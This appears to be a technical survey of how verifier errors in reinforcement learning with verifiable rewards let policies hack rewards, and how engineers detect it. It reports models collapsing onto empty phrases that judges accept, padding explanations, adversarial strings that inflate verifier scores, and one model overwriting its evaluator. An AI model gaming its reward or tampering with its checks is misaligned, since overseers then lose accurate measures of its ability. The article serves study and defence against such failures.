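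On a fixed set of solutions, style seemed to have little effect on the scores from Skywork and Qwen. Rephrasing a solution lowered the average score by only 0.01 or 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changes to content sometimes had surprisingly little effect too. Inserting a false assumption lowered Skywork's average by 0.15, and removing the question lowered Qwen's by 0.07.

Tiwari and colleagues then trained a small policy on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, using only a process reward model's scores as the reward. When the smaller Skywork model provided the scores, the reward climbed from about 0.1 to over 0.8 while accuracy never rose above about 4%, so the run would have looked very successful to anyone monitoring only the reward.

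To find out what the policy had learned, the researchers rephrased its solutions to a later year's problems without changing the mathematics. The average score had risen from 0.246 before training to 0.641 after it, and it fell to 0.472 when the solutions were reworded. The wording therefore accounts for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The other 57% survived rephrasing, but it can't be attributed to better reasoning, because the policy was still getting almost every training problem wrong.

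The result seems to contradict the earlier finding that rephrasing hardly matters. The difference may be due to model size, since the earlier test used a Skywork model with 7 billion parameters and the training run used one with 1.5 billion. Training may also have led the policy to phrases that the fixed solutions did not contain. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

With the Qwen model as verifier, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This sentence contains no wrong step, so the verifier arguably worked as specified. The fault lies in the specification, as it does when a test suite omits the inputs on which a program fails.

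The Qwen model had earlier resisted a gradient-based attack. Tiwari and colleagues used the verifiers' gradients to search for 100-token strings that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. On eight held-out solutions, the best string raised the small Skywork model's average score from 0.305 to 0.924, while the same attack slightly lowered Qwen's average. This resistance did not protect the Qwen model from a policy that stopped making claims.

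### Better writers, better-hidden mistakes

A verifier with fixed weights can also become less reliable when the answers it judges change. Zhou and colleagues had 15 language models solve problems and then judge one another's solutions without seeing the reference answers. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly weak model, but 83% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B.

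The comparison used only problems that every model got wrong at least once, so the gap can't be explained by the weaker model having easier problems. Zhou and colleagues found that weak models often contradict themselves or make other obvious mistakes. Stronger models tend to make one early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it.

A policy's errors may likewise become harder to catch as it improves during training. But Zhou and colleagues compared different models and did not train any of them. Their judges also did not see a reference answer, which would probably help them catch a wrong final result.

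Deterministic checkers can err in the opposite direction, by rejecting correct answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *From Accuracy to Robustness* that rule-based checkers for mathematics reject more correct answers as the model writing them gets stronger, partly because stronger models solve problems whose answers are hard to match by rule. These false rejections withhold rewards from correct work, while undetected wrong solutions earn rewards and may also convince an engineer who reads a few.

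### The over-optimisation law

Before RLVR became common, researchers had measured how learned rewards fail under optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgment. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on pairs labelled by the gold model, optimised policies against a proxy, and checked the results with the gold model.

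They measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point as $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$, the square root of the KL divergence between the two. For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score followed

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

and for the simpler method of sampling $n$ replies and keeping the one with the best proxy score, it followed

$$R_{\text{BoN}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d).$$

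Here $\alpha$ reflects how much the policy gains at first and $\beta$ how quickly the gains run out, and their values differ between the methods. With both methods, the gold score rises and then falls. Under the reinforcement learning formula, the score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance. Larger proxy reward models delay the decline but don't prevent it.

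The proxy score usually keeps rising after the gold score peaks, which makes this a silent failure. An engineer can calculate $d$ during a run but needs gold scores to estimate $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so the training log alone doesn't show where the peak is. Gao and colleagues could see it only because their experiment included an oracle, which was itself a reward model and could have had blind spots of its own.

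Tiwari and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Coste and colleagues in which over-optimisation coincided with a shift away from the text the reward model was trained on. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which Agrawal and colleagues used a process reward model to score whole answers, and the policy's accuracy on school arithmetic fell from 71.1% to 31.2%.

The collapses onto empty phrases fit the law less well, because it describes a policy that improves for a while and then gradually gets worse. In the run with the Qwen process reward model, the reward reached its maximum within 100 steps, and there was no useful early gain to preserve by stopping sooner. A smooth curve suits a reward model that is slightly wrong about many replies, but it is a poor guide when one short phrase earns full reward.

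### Sharp errors and strict verifiers

Learned errors can be specific rather than diffuse. The phrase "Thought process:" is a trigger with a repeatable effect, and an engineer can describe it in a bug report as easily as the off-by-one error.

Scalar reward models also have localised weaknesses. *HARVE* (2026) tests eight open reward models on pairs of replies, one sound and one that exploits a possible weakness. On average, the models scored the sound reply higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs, but every model did noticeably worse on some kinds of exploit. For hedge stripping, which presumably means removing expressions of uncertainty, one model favoured the sound reply in only 21.4% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. A breakdown by category reveals this weakness, which an overall average would conceal.

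Changing the input can narrow down the cause of an error further without examining the network's internals. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the judge's prompt and left only the response and the reference answer, Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance of empty replies to school arithmetic problems fell from 87.6% to zero. Something about seeing the question must contribute to the error. On general reasoning questions, however, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

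Even when a learned model's error has specific known triggers, it is hard to tell what else will trigger it. Zhao and colleagues searched for phrases similar to the ten known triggers and found that GPT-4o accepted "mental process" as the answer to 16.1% of school arithmetic problems. A filter that blocked only those ten phrases would have missed it. For the off-by-one error, however, a reader can list every affected case from the rule alone.

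Some learned verifiers also err mostly by rejecting right answers. Gupta and Joshi cite tests in which AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. The wrong answers were deliberately corrupted versions of right ones, and a policy's own mistakes might be harder to spot. People usually associate this pattern of errors with rule-based matchers, and an engineer could find it in the same way, by reading a handful of rejected answers.

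### Do the written reasons explain the verdict?

Zhou and colleagues noticed that when judges write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, they often solve the problem themselves and compare their solution with the response. On hard problems their solution is often wrong, and they then reject a correct response. Gupta and Joshi report that judges in the study rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

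An engineer can sometimes find a plausible explanation for such an error in the judge's written reasoning. On hard problems, a language model that checked this reasoning found a mistake in the judge's own solution in 39.1% of false rejections. It found no such mistake in the rest.

Even a visible mistake may not have caused the verdict. The judge could already have been likely to reject the answer, and that could have shaped its written solution. Zhou and colleagues did not test this by correcting the mistake in the written reasoning, letting the judge continue from there and checking whether the verdict changed. Their evidence is correlational but fairly convincing, since both solving mistakes and false rejections become more common as problems get harder.

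Asking a judge to reason before giving its verdict does not reliably make the verdict more accurate. When Zhao and colleagues asked judges to reason first and took the majority of five verdicts, Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate for empty replies fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 12.6% to 40.4%. Huang and colleagues found that simple patterns such as empty characters easily fooled verifiers that write out their reasoning, while verifiers trained to give a verdict directly were notably more robust. Zhao's judges also accepted empty replies when they answered directly, so the training probably matters as well as whether the verifier writes out its reasoning.

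An engineer can investigate a mistake in a judge's written reasoning, but like the error report in Shore's example, the mistake may only show where to start looking.

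## How training hides an error or brings it into view

Most of the error rates given so far were measured on fixed sets of answers. During training, the policy changes in response to the verifier's scores, so an error that affects 1% of answers at the start may later affect nearly all of them or disappear.

### Random errors

Suppose the false-acceptance rate $a$ is the same for every wrong answer and the false-rejection rate $b$ is the same for every right one. On average, a right answer then earns a reward of $1-b$ and a wrong answer earns $a$. The difference between them is the measure $J$ mentioned earlier:

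$$J = (1-b) - a = 1 - a - b.$$

GRPO uses only relative scores, so $J$ measures how much of the learning signal remains despite the verifier's mistakes. $J$ is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness, and negative for one that is more likely to accept a wrong answer than a right one.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used $J$ to predict how $p$, the probability of a wrong answer, changes during GRPO training:

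$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Both are positive, so the sign of $J$ determines whether wrong answers become rarer or more common. As long as $J$ is positive, the equation predicts that the policy will end up as accurate as it would with a perfect verifier, but will take longer to get there, needing roughly twice as many steps when $J$ is 0.5.

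Rad and colleagues tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python with randomly corrupted verdicts. Accuracy rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative. But not all the runs with a positive $J$ caught up in the time available. Gupta and Joshi report that at a $J$ of 0.3 the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, against 20.8 with clean rewards. The $\sigma(p)$ term may explain why false acceptances lowered the score more. When most answers are wrong, accepting many of them makes the rewards more variable, and dividing by a larger standard deviation weakens the signal.

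Gupta and Joshi also cite error rates from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) for two verifiers on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones, so its $J$ is 0.90. An LLM verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, so its $J$ is 0.50. If 4 of 16 answers to a question are right, the LLM verifier rewards, on average, 3.4 right answers and 4.0 wrong ones. The policy should still improve, because each right answer is 2.5 times as likely to earn a reward as each wrong one.

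Both values of $J$ predict learning, so $J$ alone can't show which verifier a policy will learn to hack. Cai and colleagues trained four models, and all four had better average results with the rule-based reward than with an LLM judge. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 12.6% on six mathematics benchmarks before training, 15.9% after training with the rules, and 8.7% after training with the judge. If $J$ was positive and the judge's errors were random, this model should still have improved, only more slowly. Either the judge was much less accurate on this model's answers than the MATH-500 rates suggest, or its mistakes were not random.

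### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

$J$ depends only on the average error rates, not on which wrong answers pass. Suppose two verifiers never reject a right answer. The first accepts each wrong answer with a probability of 1%, and the second accepts only wrong answers that open with a certain phrase, which initially make up 1% of all wrong answers. Both start with a $J$ of 0.99. The first verifier gives every kind of wrong answer an average reward of 0.01, so training makes each kind rarer. The second rewards a wrong answer with the phrase as much as a right one, so training makes the phrase more common, which raises the false-acceptance rate and lowers $J$.

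*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if, among answers that are equally right or wrong, it doesn't depend on the question or the response, and systematic if it does. Both kinds of verifier make systematic errors, such as the checker's off-by-one acceptances and the judges' tendency to favor opening phrases.

Cai and colleagues tested a verifier whose errors depended partly on the answer's format. It accepted 20% of wrong answers. It rejected 5% of right answers in standard formats and 45% of those in riskier ones, such as answers outside a box. $J$ was at least 0.35 for every format, but training on the verifier's rewards lowered the model's average accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%. When the researchers adjusted the updates to account for the errors, the same model reached more than 31%. The flawed rewards therefore contained enough information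 to learn from, but ordinary training did not use it well.

### Delay, plateau or collapse

Egashira and colleagues tested the effects of different verifier errors on sums of several decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, because they could check every answer exactly. They added one error at a time to an otherwise perfect verifier. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps, with 64 new questions per step and four answers to each. Both models started at about 20% accuracy. The table gives their accuracy on 500 fresh questions after training.

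| Error in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

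The random errors mostly delayed learning. So did the systematic false rejections, because the models learned to avoid the formatting mark. In an extreme version, the verifier rejected every answer in English, which at first meant almost every answer, yet both models still improved. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers.

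The systematic false acceptances did lasting damage. When near misses passed, the false-acceptance rate rose to almost 100% by about step 50. Nearly every answer then earned the same reward, so the models had little to learn from and their accuracy reached a plateau. Results were worse, especially for OLMo, when the range of accepted answers was halved so that near misses passed on only one side of the right value. The verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the models probably learned to aim too high or too low.

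Small tolerances can matter too. Egashira and colleagues also trained an instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and its accuracy plateaued even with a tolerance of one part in 10,000, which is the tolerance implied by the off-by-one errors in *Where the Verifier Fails*. With larger tolerances, the model's accuracy collapsed.

"Certainly" and "python" had such different effects because the models learned the style of answer that goes with each word, rather than just inserting the word into their usual answers. An answer that opened with "Certainly!" usually went on to do the sum properly. An answer that mentioned Python contained code that the model could not run, followed by an invented output. In one example, the model gave −33.054 when the right answer was 79.637.

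Egashira and colleagues measured this difference with a quantity they call conditional advantage. They scored the untrained model's answers with the perfect verifier, calculated each answer's advantage $A^*$, and averaged it over the set $S_t$ of answers containing the trigger $t$:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i)$$

A positive conditional advantage means that answers containing the trigger tend to be better than those without it. The researchers then repeated the experiment with many three-word triggers. "To the result" had a conditional advantage of 0.27, and accuracy plateaued at 68%. With "reason step by", at −0.13, accuracy ended at 2%, and the model repeated the prompt instead of answering. But "let me verify" did no harm despite a similar value of −0.14, and accuracy reached 89%. The untrained model used "reason step by" in 12.8% of its answers and "let me verify"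 in only 5.9%. The model probably stopped using the rarer phrase before its undeserved rewards could outweigh the benefit of answering correctly.

Models differ in how often they produce a phrase at the start, so the same verifier fault can be disastrous for one model and harmless for another. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, and it learned about as well with the faulty verifier as with the perfect one. Auditing the verifier alone could have revealed the fault, but not how it would affect either model.

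These experiments used planted errors and simple arithmetic, though a 32-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. Real verifiers may have several interacting faults. The verifier was a program in every run, so a policy can exploit a fixed rule as thoroughly as it can exploit a neural network.

### Rules and judges compared in training

Huang and colleagues compared rule-based checkers and learned judges directly. As in the audits described earlier, the answers that the checkers accepted were almost always right. But the three checkers accepted only 86% of the right answers on average, and only 78% on one difficult problem set.

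Huang and colleagues added a small language model to review the answers the rules had rejected and recover some of them. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with this hybrid verifier and with the rules alone. At each checkpoint, they used GPT-4o as an oracle to grade answers to 1,000 training questions. The policy's best average score was 55.0% with the rules alone and 57.3% with the hybrid. The rules' false rejections therefore lowered the policy's score, and the reward curve did not show this loss. Longer training did not close the gap, which is hard to explain if false rejections only delay learning.

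The researchers then fine-tuned the reviewing model to verify answers. Among the answers the rules had rejected, it recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were correct. But it did worse in training. Its reward surged at around iteration 450, and the oracle's grades soon fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single character such as "{" or with long gibberish. The rewards from the rules and the original hybrid stayed close to the oracle's grades.

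This comparison partly supports the common claim, because the learned verifier failed through false acceptances that the policy could exploit. But not every learned verifier in the study was hacked. Reward from xVerify-3B, which gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning, stayed within 0.004 of the oracle throughout. In a separate test before fine-tuning, the reviewing model accepted 23.6% of answers consisting of an empty symbol. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy was not strong enough to exploit this weakness. If so, the good result in training depended partly on the policy's limitations.

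A policy can hack a program in much the same way. Gupta and Joshi describe work by Helff and colleagues on tasks where a model sees labelled examples and has to infer the logical rule behind them. The checker tests only whether the submitted rule gives the right labels. Models trained with RLVR often listed each example's label instead of giving a general rule, and the checker accepted this. One model did this on up to 74% of hard tasks. During training, the checker's reward and the true reward began to diverge at about step 250, and by step 500 the gap was 3.5 on a scale of 10. The checker had no coding error and its verdicts were fully reproducible, but it tested for correct labels, which a model can produce without finding the rule.

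A policy does not always learn to exploit a gap in a checker. Gupta and Joshi also cite work by Zhang on programming tasks whose tests accept some wrong programs. The weak tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on held-out tasks changed by only 0.20 points. The wrong programs apparently had no common feature that the policy could learn to reproduce. An engineer who relied on the training reward would have overestimated the policy's progress, but the resulting model would have been no worse.

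### Good enough or destructive?

Researchers have reached apparently opposite conclusions about how much verifier error training can withstand. Plesner and colleagues (2026) concluded that an imperfect verifier is good enough, while Zhu and Kang (2026) found that noisy data is destructive. Gupta and Joshi argue in their survey that most such conflicts disappear once we account for the type of error.

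Plesner and colleagues trained models on programming tasks with some unit-test verdicts reversed. When they reversed every verdict in up to 15% of the groups of answers, the best validation reward stayed within 2 points of the clean run's. Zhu and Kang replaced correct reference answers with wrong answers the model itself had given. Replacing every reference lowered the MATH-500 score by 9.0 points, even though 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers were right.

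A wrong reference answer leads to right answers being rejected and rewards a mistake the model already tends to make. For that question, $b$ is 1 and $J$ equals $-a$, so training pushes the policy toward the mistake. But the rewarded mistake differs from question to question, and no single phrase earns a reward on all of them. This may be why Zhu and Kang saw a gradual loss of accuracy rather than the collapse that "python" caused.

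The type of error explains only part of the conflict. Plesner and colleagues also reversed verdicts on individual answers at random, and a 10% rate lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Reversing whole groups at random did less damage, even at a 15% rate. GRPO's arithmetic may explain the difference. If all 16 answers to a question are wrong and the verifier accepts one by mistake, that answer gets an advantage of +3.87. A right answer gets only +1.73 when 4 of 16 are right. If the verifier accepts all 16 wrong answers, their advantages are zero. Reversing a whole group therefore does no harm on the hardest questions, where single reversals produce the largest misleading updates.

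The outcome also depends on the model. Gupta and Joshi cite a study by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards reversed for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed the rewards for only 30%. The average $J$ at that rate is 0.4, which should only have slowed learning.

When Plesner and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter language model as the verifier, the policy plateaued at a best reward of 0.704. With a 30-billion-parameter verifier, the best reward was 0.871. Tolerance of injected random errors is therefore weak evidence that a real verifier with the same error rate would be good enough.

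### How reward rises while accuracy falls

Moya and colleagues, who proved that the training record alone cannot reveal accepted errors, also worked out when those errors make accuracy fall. Let $P$ be the share of answers that the verifier accepts and $h$ the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the verifier never rejects a right answer, accuracy is $P(1-h)$. It falls when

$$P\,\dot{h} > (1-h)\,\dot{P},$$

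where the dots mark rates of change. The left side is the accuracy lost as accepted answers shift towards wrong ones, and the right side is the accuracy gained as more answers pass. For example, suppose acceptance rises from 60% to 80% while the wrong share of accepted answers rises from 10% to 40%. The average reward has gone up by a third, but accuracy has dropped from 54% to 48%.

Their analysis identifies two forces that can increase the wrong share. First, accepted errors contribute to each update in proportion to how common they already are, so they can grow faster as they become more common. Second, an update that favours right answers over rejected ones can also favour accepted errors, for example if right answers and accepted errors share a confident, well-formatted style. This second force can also shrink the wrong share.

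The analysis treats training as a smooth climb toward higher reward, without sampling noise. In this idealised setting, the average reward never falls, even if the verifier is unsound. Moya and colleagues also trained a language model whose reward rose while its accuracy fell.

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task with an exact oracle so that they could compare the reward with the truth for every answer. Access rules allow or block an AI agent's action based on ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. A language model explains each decision by citing the features behind it. There are only 124,416 possible combinations of feature values, so a program can work out exactly which features mattered to each decision. The true reward is high when an explanation cites the features that mattered and no others.

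The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with the exact reward and with flawed versions of it. The model started with a true reward of 0.731.

| What the training reward checked | Final training reward | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly which features mattered | same as true reward | 0.871 |
| Whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision | 0.940 | 0.667 |
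| Whether the explanation left out any feature that mattered | 0.974 | 0.692 |
| Only whether the stated decision was right | 1.000 | 0.714 |

Citing extra features never makes an explanation insufficient, so the model learned to pad its explanations. One explanation cited eight features when only three determined the decision. When the reward checked only the decision, almost every answer passed from the start, and 137 of the 150 steps gave the model nothing to learn from.

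All of these flawed rewards applied fixed rules. The study also trained a model with an LLM judge, and it did about as well as the model trained with the exact reward. The judge had a narrow job, since it only identified which features an explanation cited, and a program calculated the reward from them. Even so, the policy in this experiment hacked two fixed rules but not the learned component.

Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each flawed reward scored the worse of two explanations higher. The reward that encouraged padding did so in 20.8% of comparisons, and a reward with heavy random noise did so in 30.8%. Yet the noisy reward only weakened learning, while the padding reward did more harm because its mistakes all favoured padding, which the policy could easily produce. This harm recurred in all ten replication runs, though its size varied and it was clear in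 seven.

Another flawed reward came from an outdated set of access rules. With one important rule missing, the program made the wrong decision for 10.1% of all combinations of features. It raised no error because the outdated rules were still a valid program, so someone would have to compare them with the current rules to find the fault. The program ranked the worse explanation higher in only 4.2% of comparisons, so it might still train a model tolerably well, though it would be wrong about 10% of the time as a check on the decisions themselves.

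### What shows up during a run

A plateau is easy to mistake for the natural end of training, because the reward also rises and then levels off near its maximum when a policy has mastered its task. Accuracy may have improved too, as it did in the runs that rewarded "Certainly", so a few sample answers will look fine. To tell the difference, the engineer would need to know how much more the policy could have improved.

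Training can also hide false rejections. When Egashira and colleagues' verifier rejected answers in English, the average reward was close to zero at first, which an engineer would probably notice. The reward recovered as the models adapted, even though the verifier was still wrong. The remaining sign of the error was that a model answered English questions in Chinese.

A collapse is more likely to expose the error, but usually not through the reward. Very short responses exposed the judge that accepted empty openers. Some of Egashira and colleagues' collapsing runs instead produced answers so long that the team set a four-hour limit, and 18 runs ended before their planned 300 steps. Huang and colleagues' policy produced gibberish that any reader would have recognised.

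Test harnesses can allow the same kind of collapse. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which a model could overwrite the program that evaluated it. The model ended up hacking the evaluator 99.9% of the time and solving 1.2% of the tasks.

Whether a training run collapses can depend on chance. The survey describes work by Li and colleagues in which five of ten runs with the same judge collapsed, mostly onto empty outputs. The judge had the same weakness in the other five runs, but an engineer who had seen only one of those would have had no reason to suspect it.

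Ranking runs by their reward curves can even put a worse run above a better one. In Egashira and colleagues' experiment, a policy that mentions Python in every answer earns full reward while getting almost every sum wrong, whereas the reward with the perfect verifier levels off at around 0.9.

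## How errors are noticed, and how soon

Engineers notice some verifier errors in the training step where they first occur, because the program stops. They notice others only when people use the finished model and complain. Between these two points, they can watch the reward curve, compare the reward with an oracle, test the policy on held-out tasks, and read the policy's outputs or have a monitor read them.

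### Exceptions and failure counts

An uncaught exception is the fastest of these signals. Developers who catch exceptions to keep a long run going can get much of the same information by logging at every step how many answers failed to parse, how many test runs timed out, and how many groups of answers all scored zero. The three-step cascade in *Where the Verifier Fails* crashed on 12.7% of equivalent rewrites, and in training even a much lower rate would stand out in the first step's log. If the number of unparsed answers doubles at step 300 and nobody has changed the checker, the policy has probably begun to write its answers differently.

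Such counts mainly catch deterministic checkers that break down partway. They also catch missing or malformed verdicts from an LLM judge, but with a scalar reward model they catch little beyond faults in the surrounding program. They do not change after an off-by-one acceptance or a judge's approval of "Thought process:".

Programmers can add checks so that more errors raise an alarm, but someone has to think of the right checks. Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, tested how well AI agents do so. The agents wrote and repeatedly improved programs for five tasks: the arcade games Seaquest and Kangaroo, the survival game Craftax, the scaling of a simulated web service, and a daily report compiled from several apps. For some programs, the researchers asked the agent to state what each rule relied on and to check this at every step. They then changed the environment,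 for example by altering what an action did, and examined the cases where a program's performance fell by more than half.

The checks written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, missed 52% of these failures in Seaquest, 55% in Kangaroo, 64% in the web service and 89% in the daily report. They caught all eight in Craftax. The percentages are imprecise because there were few programs outside Seaquest; for Kangaroo, the 95% interval runs from 13% to 91%.

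One Seaquest program checked that reaching a diver added one to the number of divers on board. When the researchers made the divers swim away from the submarine, it never reached another one, so the check produced no further results and raised no alarm as rescues fell to zero. A simple rule that raised an alarm when successes fell below half their usual number missed only 7% of the Seaquest failures. These checks monitor task programs rather than training rewards, but a test harness can have the same weakness if it checks every graded answer but never checks that answers are still arriving.

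Once the instructions explained that Codex would be called back only if a check broke, its misses with new programs fell from 69% to 6% in Seaquest and from 95% to 0% in the daily report. Three open models given the same explanation for the daily report still missed between 84% and 100%.

### Jumps in the reward curve

The average reward is available after every step, and a sudden change in it is hard to miss. A steep drop suggests something in the harness has broken, as with Du and colleagues' failed builds. A steep rise may mean the policy has found an exploit, as it did with Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier. This can also happen early. In Li and colleagues' collapsed runs, the policy had settled on empty outputs within about 170 steps, according to Gupta and Joshi.

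A verifier that has been wrong since the first step causes no jump in the curve, and neither does an exploit that spreads slowly. A rise can also be genuine learning. Moya and colleagues prove that the training record alone cannot settle the question. They also show that even if someone knows that some accepted answers are wrong, any method they use to label a given accepted answer from the record will be wrong at least half the time in some possible case. A jump is therefore a reason to read some outputs, and this applies equally to programs and learned models.

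### The gap between reward and oracle

An engineer can compare the reward with a second, more trusted score. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes such a comparison for training in which an LLM judge grades answers against a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. Every 20 steps, the policy answers questions unlike those in training, and both the training judge and a stronger judge from a different model family grade each answer. The researchers track the gap between the two scores, along with the share of criteria that the training judge marks as satisfied but the stronger judge rejects.

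This comparison doesn't flag a judge that scores every answer too high by the same amount, because the gap between its scores and the oracle's stays constant. A growing gap suggests that the policy is learning to score well with one judge specifically. The comparison misses any mistake that both judges make, and it can't detect a problem between scheduled runs. For a deterministic checker, the oracle might be a longer test suite or a person with the answer key. If the oracle also grades rejected answers, the gap can reveal false rejections.

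Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used a gap of this kind to measure how long a policy takes to exploit a learned verifier's bias. They planted the bias themselves, so they knew exactly how much of each reward came from it:

$$r_{\text{training}} = r_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

Here $r_{\text{clean}}$ is an ordinary judge's score, and $b$ is 1 if a second judge finds the planted feature in the answer and 0 otherwise. The experiments used a 4-billion-parameter model, trained on two tasks with four biases each.

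| Task | What the planted bias rewarded | Onset of hacking (step) | Range across thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | Well-wishing tone | 68 | 68–79 |
| Health questions | Certain phrases, such as "feel free" | 91 | 91–95 |
| Instruction following | Certain words, such as "empower" | 116 | 115–161 |
| Instruction following | A three-part format | 301 | 301–443 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 |
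| Instruction following | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 |
| Instruction following | Well-wishing tone | Never | – |
| Health questions | A set format | Never | – |

The onset is the first step at which the average bonus exceeds a threshold and the feature is common among the highest-scoring answers. Wang and colleagues tried twelve combinations of thresholds and took the most frequent result. Each answer with the feature earned a bonus of 0.5, and the bonus thresholds were 0.08 to 0.12, so 16% to 24% of all answers were earning the bonus by the onset. The first distorted reward could have come hundreds of steps earlier. The researchers calculated the onset afterwards, so it also doesn't show when a person noticed anything.

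The policy exploited a bias sooner when the rewarded feature tended to accompany good answers. Wang and colleagues compared the odds of finding the feature in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. Hacking began at step 68 or 116 when the odds were about equal or slightly higher for successful answers, and at step 460 or 478 when they were only about half as high for successful answers as for unsuccessful ones. This agrees with Egashira and colleagues' finding about triggers that accompany better answers, though it rests on six runs. In the two runs without hacking, the judge was just as biased, but the feature was probably too rare for the policy to discover in time.

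For the health phrases, raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the onset of hacking from step 133 to step 70, so a smaller fault can take longer to become visible. Once hacking began, it could spread quickly. With the standard bonus, the phrases appeared in 20% of high-scoring answers at step 93 and in 60% at step 111, so an oracle check every 20 steps could find little wrong at one check and most of the best-scoring answers affected at the next.

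### Held-out evaluations

Developers usually run held-out tests at checkpoints or after training, so the results tend to arrive later than those of a regular oracle check. Research on reward hacking relies heavily on held-out tests because, as Arunkumar and colleagues note, the true reward for an individual output is normally unavailable.

A held-out test can catch any error that has damaged the policy's ability, whether the verifier was a program or a network. It is less good at showing that training should have improved the policy more. Wang and colleagues' model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training and 47.4 after training without a planted bias. The models that learned to exploit the phrase and tone biases scored 44.4 and 43.2, respectively. Without the clean run, a developer would have taken both for modest improvements. Only the self-praising model, at 36.1, fell below its starting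 score.

The evaluation can also have the same weakness as the verifier. On Arena-Hard, a general test in which a language model compares answers in pairs, the self-praising model from the instruction-following task scored 10.5, while the model trained without bias scored 8.5. On IFBench, which tests instruction following, the self-praising model scored almost ten points lower than the other model. Wang and colleagues suggest that the language model comparing the answers favours some of the same features as the biased judge. A held-out programming test can have a similar problem if it omits the same inputs as the training tests.

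### How many outputs to read

Reading outputs at random is slower than watching a curve, but it can reveal errors that leave the curve looking normal. Suppose that a fault affects a share $p$ of cases and that a reviewer who sees an affected case recognises the fault with probability $q$. The chance of finding it in $n$ random checks is

$$P(\text{found}) = 1 - (1 - pq)^n.$$

| Share affected ($p$) | Chance of recognising it ($q$) | Found in 100 checks | Checks needed for a 90% chance |
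|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 1 | 99.98% | 28 |
| 8% | 0.1 | 55% | 287 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 1% | 23,025 |

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a fault that escaped attention even though it exposed about 8% of Claude models' written reasoning to the reward function. A fault that affects one case in 10,000 is too rare to find by reading cases at random, so an automatic search is the only practical option.

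Learned rewards mainly lower $q$. If a maths checker accepts 15 when the answer key has 12, a reviewer can see the error in seconds. But no reference shows that an essay deserved 0.6 when a reward model gave it 0.8. The reviewer will spot gibberish or an empty reply but may well agree with a score that is somewhat too high. Programs can have a low $q$ too. To recognise that a bad patch passed an incomplete test suite, a reviewer has to think of an input on which the patch fails. $q$ depends on whether reviewers have something independent to compare the score with, as they usually do with answer matchers.

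Knowing what to look for raises $q$ considerably. Five members of Wang's team labelled 120 answers by how strongly each showed the planted feature, without knowing which training step each answer came from. Pairs of labellers agreed 85% of the time on average. But they had definitions and examples of the feature, which an engineer facing an unknown bias would not have.

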